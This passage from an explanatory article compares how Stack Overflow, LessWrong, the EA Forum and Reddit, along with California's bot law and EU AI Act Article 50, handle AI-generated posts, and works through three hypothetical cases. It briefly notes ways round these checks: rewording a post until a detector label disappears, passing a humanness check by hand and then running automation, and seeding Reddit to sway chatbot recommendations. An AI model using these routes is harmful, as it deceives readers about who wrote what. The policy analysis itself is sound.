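The words "AI-edited" make the written rule much broader than a ban on bots. It applies to a person who writes their own argument and asks a model to improve the English. The guideline does not define editing, so a strict reader might include a grammar checker that runs on a language model. Moderators are unlikely to notice such light changes, so this part of the rule mostly burdens members honest enough to obey it, including those who write in a second language.

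The guideline also mentions only comments. Liam Porr's GPT-3 article reached the top of Hacker News as a link, so it would not break the current guideline, although moderators could still remove it under an unwritten rule. But members who find similar prose in a comment can now report it for breaking a published rule.

### Stack Overflow's moderators go on strike

Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers in 2022. According to DevClass's *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, the site's help page explains that users expect answers from people, that the models can't reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere. Copying one onto the site therefore adds little, even when it is correct.

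Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites. Volunteers do most of the moderating. Members gain powers to edit, close and delete posts as they earn reputation, and they elect a few moderators to handle difficult cases. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a dispute over AI content between moderators and the company that owns the network in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*. On 29 May 2023 the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging AI content. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with the private version. Moderators organised through a private Discord server, launched a public petition on 5 June and stopped work.

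The company's reason was that moderators were punishing innocent people. Its vice president of community, Philippe Beaudette, told IT Brew (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023) that detection tools had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives". He said their use coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of users with few or no previous contributions.

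That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who join a site to paste in ChatGPT's answers also have little or no history there, so suspensions of new users would have risen even if every suspension had been deserved. To show that the moderators were wrong, the company would have needed answers it knew people had written. Its general worry was still reasonable, because detectors of that period made many mistakes.

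The two sides also disagreed about the size of the strike. Beaudette spoke of a small number of moderators, 22 percent. One participant told IT Brew that the 127 moderators involved made up most, if not all, of the network's most active moderation teams. Both descriptions can be accurate if a fifth of the moderators did most of the work. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, their own spam-detection program, and a user later complained that spam had visibly increased on some sites.

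The strike was about more than language models. Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 people, and found that relations between members and the company had been getting worse for years. Members resented decisions made without them, including one in 2019 that had badly damaged their trust in the company. During the strike they also learned that the chief executive had pushed to stop publishing the regular downloadable copies of the sites' content. The AI policy set off the strike, but it might not have done so if the company had had more goodwill.

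In August 2023 the company withdrew the policy. A staff post on Stack Exchange set out a temporary replacement, which sorted signs of machine writing into strong, weak and unacceptable. Moderators could act on one strong sign or several weak ones. They did not have to file their reasons each time, but had to be able to give them if staff asked.

Combining weak signs that an answer was generated makes sense if the signs are unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three signs is three times as common in generated answers as in human ones. One sign alone proves very little, but if the three are unrelated, the full combination is 27 times as common in generated answers as in human ones. If the signs tend to occur together, as a formal tone and flawless punctuation do, the second and third add much less evidence.

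The list of signs is secret. The company was willing to publish some of it, but the moderators voted against this because anyone who knew the signs could avoid them. One user complained that this left everybody else with a "secret and empty policy". Another wondered why moderators had to meet special conditions for generated text when the company trusted them to deal with spam and vote-rigging. A person suspended by mistake can appeal, and staff can check the moderator's reasons, but the person can't see what counts as evidence.

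One contributor to the discussion suggested keeping the list out of the policy. The policy was part of an agreement that every moderator signs, and changing it requires a period of review. Models and the patterns that reveal them change faster than that.

The company behind Stack Overflow has become less strict about machine-written answers on its other sites. DevClass reports that the company has tested an "Answer Assistant" there to reduce the number of unanswered questions.

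### LessWrong makes authors mark the model's words

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, allows text written by language models if the author identifies it. Its first policy, from 2025, told people who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They had to check and vouch for everything and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. AI agents needed a human collaborator willing to vouch for the result, unless they had little-known information that could substantially improve humanity's prospects.

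The moderators later admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. In March 2026 LessWrong replaced the policy. Authors must now put a model's text in a separate block whose heading names the model. This applies to text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and to a person's text that a model substantially edited. It does not apply to light editing, code, or research help that the author writes up in their own words.

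The site enforces the rule with a detector that scores each post, and it automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold at the same time. The check now also applies to established users, who used to be exempt. An author who forgets or refuses to mark a generated post may therefore be unable to publish it.

Some authors objected to the rule, including the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who dictates his drafts, has Google's Gemini tidy them up in his own style and then edits the result. He thought he would have had to mark several of his most popular posts as a model's work, and said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He feared readers would take the block as a sign that the text was worthless.

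The moderators replied that tidying up dictation was fine and that the detector gave his posts a score of zero. This settled his case, but the boundary remained vague because it depends on whether a model's editing is "substantial", and the policy's footnote on that word reads "We'll know it when we see it." Another moderator put the line somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

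Nanda also proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. One moderator didn't trust people to make that judgement correctly. He said that new users posted such declarations above poor generated text every day, and that even respected members often got it wrong. He offered to let authors ask for an exemption before publishing. That protects readers better than a declaration, but it makes more work for careful authors and for the moderators who answer them.

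A label giving the share of machine-written text would be simpler, but the same moderator rejected that too. Posts on LessWrong often contain remarks such as "I was surprised by this". If a post is half generated, a reader who knows only the percentage can't tell whether the author was really surprised. With a marked block, readers can tell, as long as they notice it. At least one early reader did not, and thought that only the paragraph containing the model's name was generated.

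### The EA Forum gives up on self-disclosure

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), first asked authors to disclose their use of language models at the top of a post. This failed in two ways, according to the EA Forum (2026). People who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, wrote unnecessary disclosures. Others generated posts with little effort and claimed at the top to have substantially edited and endorsed them.

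Cautious authors disclosed too much because it was safer, so readers had to read a sentence about copy-editing before each post. A less scrupulous author could technically comply and still mislead, and the people whose disclosures readers most needed had the strongest reason to make them sound harmless.

On 3 July 2026 the forum replaced these statements with automatic labels. It scores each new post with the detector Pangram and sorts it by score into one of four groups: no label, partly AI-written, mostly AI-written, or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate", though they published no figures. They made the groups wide so that the labels would not depend on exact scores, and set the cutoffs so that some posts with a little generated text would go unlabelled.

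Labeling a post doesn't remove it, though the moderators hide the worst posts from the front page. They wanted a middle way between banning generated text, which some writers find helpful, and relying only on readers' votes, which would waste time on posts that look good but contain few ideas. Anyone who feeds popular posts into a model and publishes its replies to build a reputation can expect a ban under the older rules against spam.

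Authors can save a draft, wait a few seconds and see the label their post would get. If the label is wrong, they can contact the moderators before posting. The preview also lets a dishonest author reword a generated post until the label disappears.

The labels describe wording, and members disagreed about whether wording is what matters. One argued that a person can do more harm by repeating a model's mistaken research in their own words than by letting a model phrase ideas they have checked. Another replied that votes can sort out bad research, but readers can't tell whose words they are reading. This member wanted to know they were talking to a person, whatever the quality of the argument. The labels are useful for that, but less so for translated posts, because a label such as "mostly AI-written" doesn't show that the ideas are the author's own. The forum still recommends that authors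 who let a model redraft their English add a note.

### Reddit checks the account instead of the text

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the site's current approach to automated accounts on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". An account that uses automation in a permitted way gets an "[App]" label. "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine", Huffman said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label, one for programs built with Reddit's own tools and one for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or their developers have registered. The label has appeared on account profiles since 31 March.

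Reddit removes about 100,000 spam accounts and malicious bots a day on average, which PPC Land (2026) notes is a long-standing operation and not a new crackdown. For ordinary users, the change is that Reddit may ask for evidence that a person is behind a suspicious account, and can restrict the account if it fails the check. Posting speed is one possible trigger, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

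Huffman had announced a plan for such checks in 2025, after the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview. He wrote that Reddit needed to know whether a user was human, but that "we never want to know your name or who you are" (quoted in Social Media Today).

### Proving you are human without giving your name

According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit started with methods that run on the user's device, such as passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a pair of matching digital keys, a private one that the device keeps secret and a public one that the website stores. To check a user, the website sends the device a random number. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The website can then verify the signature with the public key. The website never receives the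 fingerprint or face, and the signature doesn't contain a name.

Passing the check shows that somebody probably touched a device at that moment. It doesn't show that a person wrote the account's posts, or rule out that the same person has many other accounts. The operator of an automated account could pass the check by hand and then switch the automation back on.

A second method is meant to prove that each user is a different person. Huffman named World ID, which recognises people by a biometric scan. In the arrangement he described, the outside company confirms to Reddit that it has seen a unique human, without revealing who the person is or learning their Reddit username. Someone who wanted fifty verified accounts would then need fifty people. The drawback is that users have to trust a company with a scan of their body.

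The third option is to check government identity documents, which Reddit calls the least secure, least private and least preferred method. Reddit says it would do this only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia. An outside service would examine the document and give Reddit only the result.

Huffman promised that checks would be rare, but if Reddit challenged even one in 10,000 of its 121 million daily users (an invented rate), about 12,000 people would have to prove each day that they were human. Some users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory. One said that Instagram had wrongly classified her account as automated and had not restored it even after she sent videos of herself.

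Reddit also plans to use other users' reports and remarks as signals. PPC Land notes that people could trigger a check on someone whose opinions they dislike by reporting them, and that Huffman's post described no specific safeguard against this. The label might also go to a human moderator who uses a small script for repetitive tasks but types every comment themselves.

### What Reddit leaves to its communities

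The new rules mostly don't cover AI-generated text that a person posts. Huffman called AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said that Reddit's priority was to make sure a live human was behind each account. Individual communities can set stricter rules, as r/changemyview had done before the Zurich team began posting there.

Much of the work therefore falls to their volunteer moderators, and advertisers have added to it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on Reddit's discussions when they recommend products, so a company can try to influence their answers by planting praise there. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that moderators of r/biohackers, a community for people who experiment with supplements and drugs, said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly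 flooding it with posts for this purpose. The moderators responded by banning new posts about both subjects.

The ban is easy to enforce because a moderator only has to recognise the topic, not work out who wrote the post or why. But it also stops members from asking honest questions about peptides. In July 2026, Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* reported that Reddit had begun using its own AI against this stealth marketing. If that works, communities may not have to ban whole subjects, though an innocent member who praises a product could be mistaken for an advertiser.

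### Rules that come with the model

People who use a company's model also accept its conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for deceit, spam or impersonation. The impersonation rule fits an account that pretends to be a particular person, but less clearly one that pretends to be an invented person, such as the abuse survivor in the Zurich experiment. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid users to represent a model's output as human-written, whether the supposed writer is real or invented.

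OpenAI can close a customer's account, but it first has to trace a forum post to that customer, and forum members usually can't help. Its terms also apply only to its own services. Yannic Kilcher trained an open model and ran his own bots on 4chan, so no model provider could have switched them off.

### California's bot law

California passed its bot disclosure law in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. It applies only when the user does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a commercial sale or purchase or to influence a vote in an election. Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot.

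The law is narrowed further by its definition of a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An employee who pastes a model's text into an ordinary account is arguably not running a bot. The statute puts no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement relies on the state's general law against unfair competition.

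Lawmakers wrote the law before GPT-3 existed, when the typical political or commercial bot repeated prepared messages. The law doesn't mention language models, but it would apply to a model that ran such an account.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains a broader set of transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Three of them matter for forums.

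Companies or people who provide an AI system meant to interact directly with humans must design it so that those humans learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. A bot that answers strangers on a forum seems to fit this description, and it isn't obvious that the bot is an AI if it has a human name and a made-up biography.

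Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can recognise it. Anthropic introduced watermarks in August to meet this duty. The 2026 amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. Readers cannot see the mark, so it helps only forums that can check for it.

Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, have a separate duty to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

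### Three cases

Three cases illustrate how these rules differ. In the first, a hobbyist, for fun, lets a language model answer questions from an account with a human name. In the second, a university team secretly posts persuasive comments written by a model, to study how people react. In the third, a company uses a model to write posts that recommend its product in the voice of satisfied customers.

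| Rule | Hobbyist's bot | Covert study | Disguised advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and Stack Overflow | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| LessWrong | Must mark the model's text | Must mark the model's text | Must mark the model's text |
| EA Forum | Label if the detector flags a post | Label if the detector flags a post | Same label, which does not reveal the sponsor |
| Reddit's sitewide rules on automation | App label | App label if software does the posting | App label if software does the posting |
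| California's law | Not covered | Not covered, unless it aims to sway an election | Covered if a bot deceives buyers |
| Article 50 | Unclear | Probably exempt | Covered if a bot talks to people |

California's law doesn't cover the hobbyist, because the bot isn't used to sell anything or win votes. The AI Act exempts people who use a system purely for personal purposes from the duties of deployers. But this hobbyist also built the bot, and the Act's definition of a provider can include someone who puts a system into service for their own use. On a strict reading, the duty to inform people might therefore apply to the hobbyist. A regulator seems unlikely to make this a priority, and nobody would know whom to pursue if the operator stayed as anonymous as the one behind thegentlemetre.

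The narrator of Araoz's story would be even safer. His account would not count as a bot under California law, because he writes about half of the posts himself. His readers also do not interact directly with an AI system in any obvious sense.

A covert study falls outside California's law for the same reason as the hobbyist's bot, unless the researchers try to change how people vote in an actual election. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A team that built its own software for choosing and posting comments, as the Zurich researchers did, could probably rely on this exemption. A team that only used a commercial chatbot would have a weaker claim, although the duty to inform people might not apply at all if its members posted the text by hand.

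That leaves the platforms to stop such studies. Reddit's new rules would have required the App label on the Zurich accounts, because software posted their comments, and the label would have defeated the study's purpose. Researchers who pasted in the comments by hand could pass every check that a human is using the account. They would still break r/changemyview's rule against AI comments, but the Zurich team ran its study despite that rule.

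The advertiser faces the most legal restrictions. A bot that poses as a customer and lies about the product to someone in California meets every condition for violating the state's statute. In the EU, a company that builds a bot to chat with potential buyers must make sure they know it is a bot. The advertiser can avoid both rules by having an employee post the generated text. Article 50's duty to disclose published text is unlikely to apply, since an ordinary product recommendation is hardly a matter of public interest and the employee's review may lift the duty.

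Older consumer law closes much of this gap. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders to pose as consumers, and a 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans businesses from creating fake customer testimonials, including AI-generated ones. These rules apply whether a model or an employee wrote the praise, so an investigator only has to show that the supposed customer did not exist or was working for the seller.
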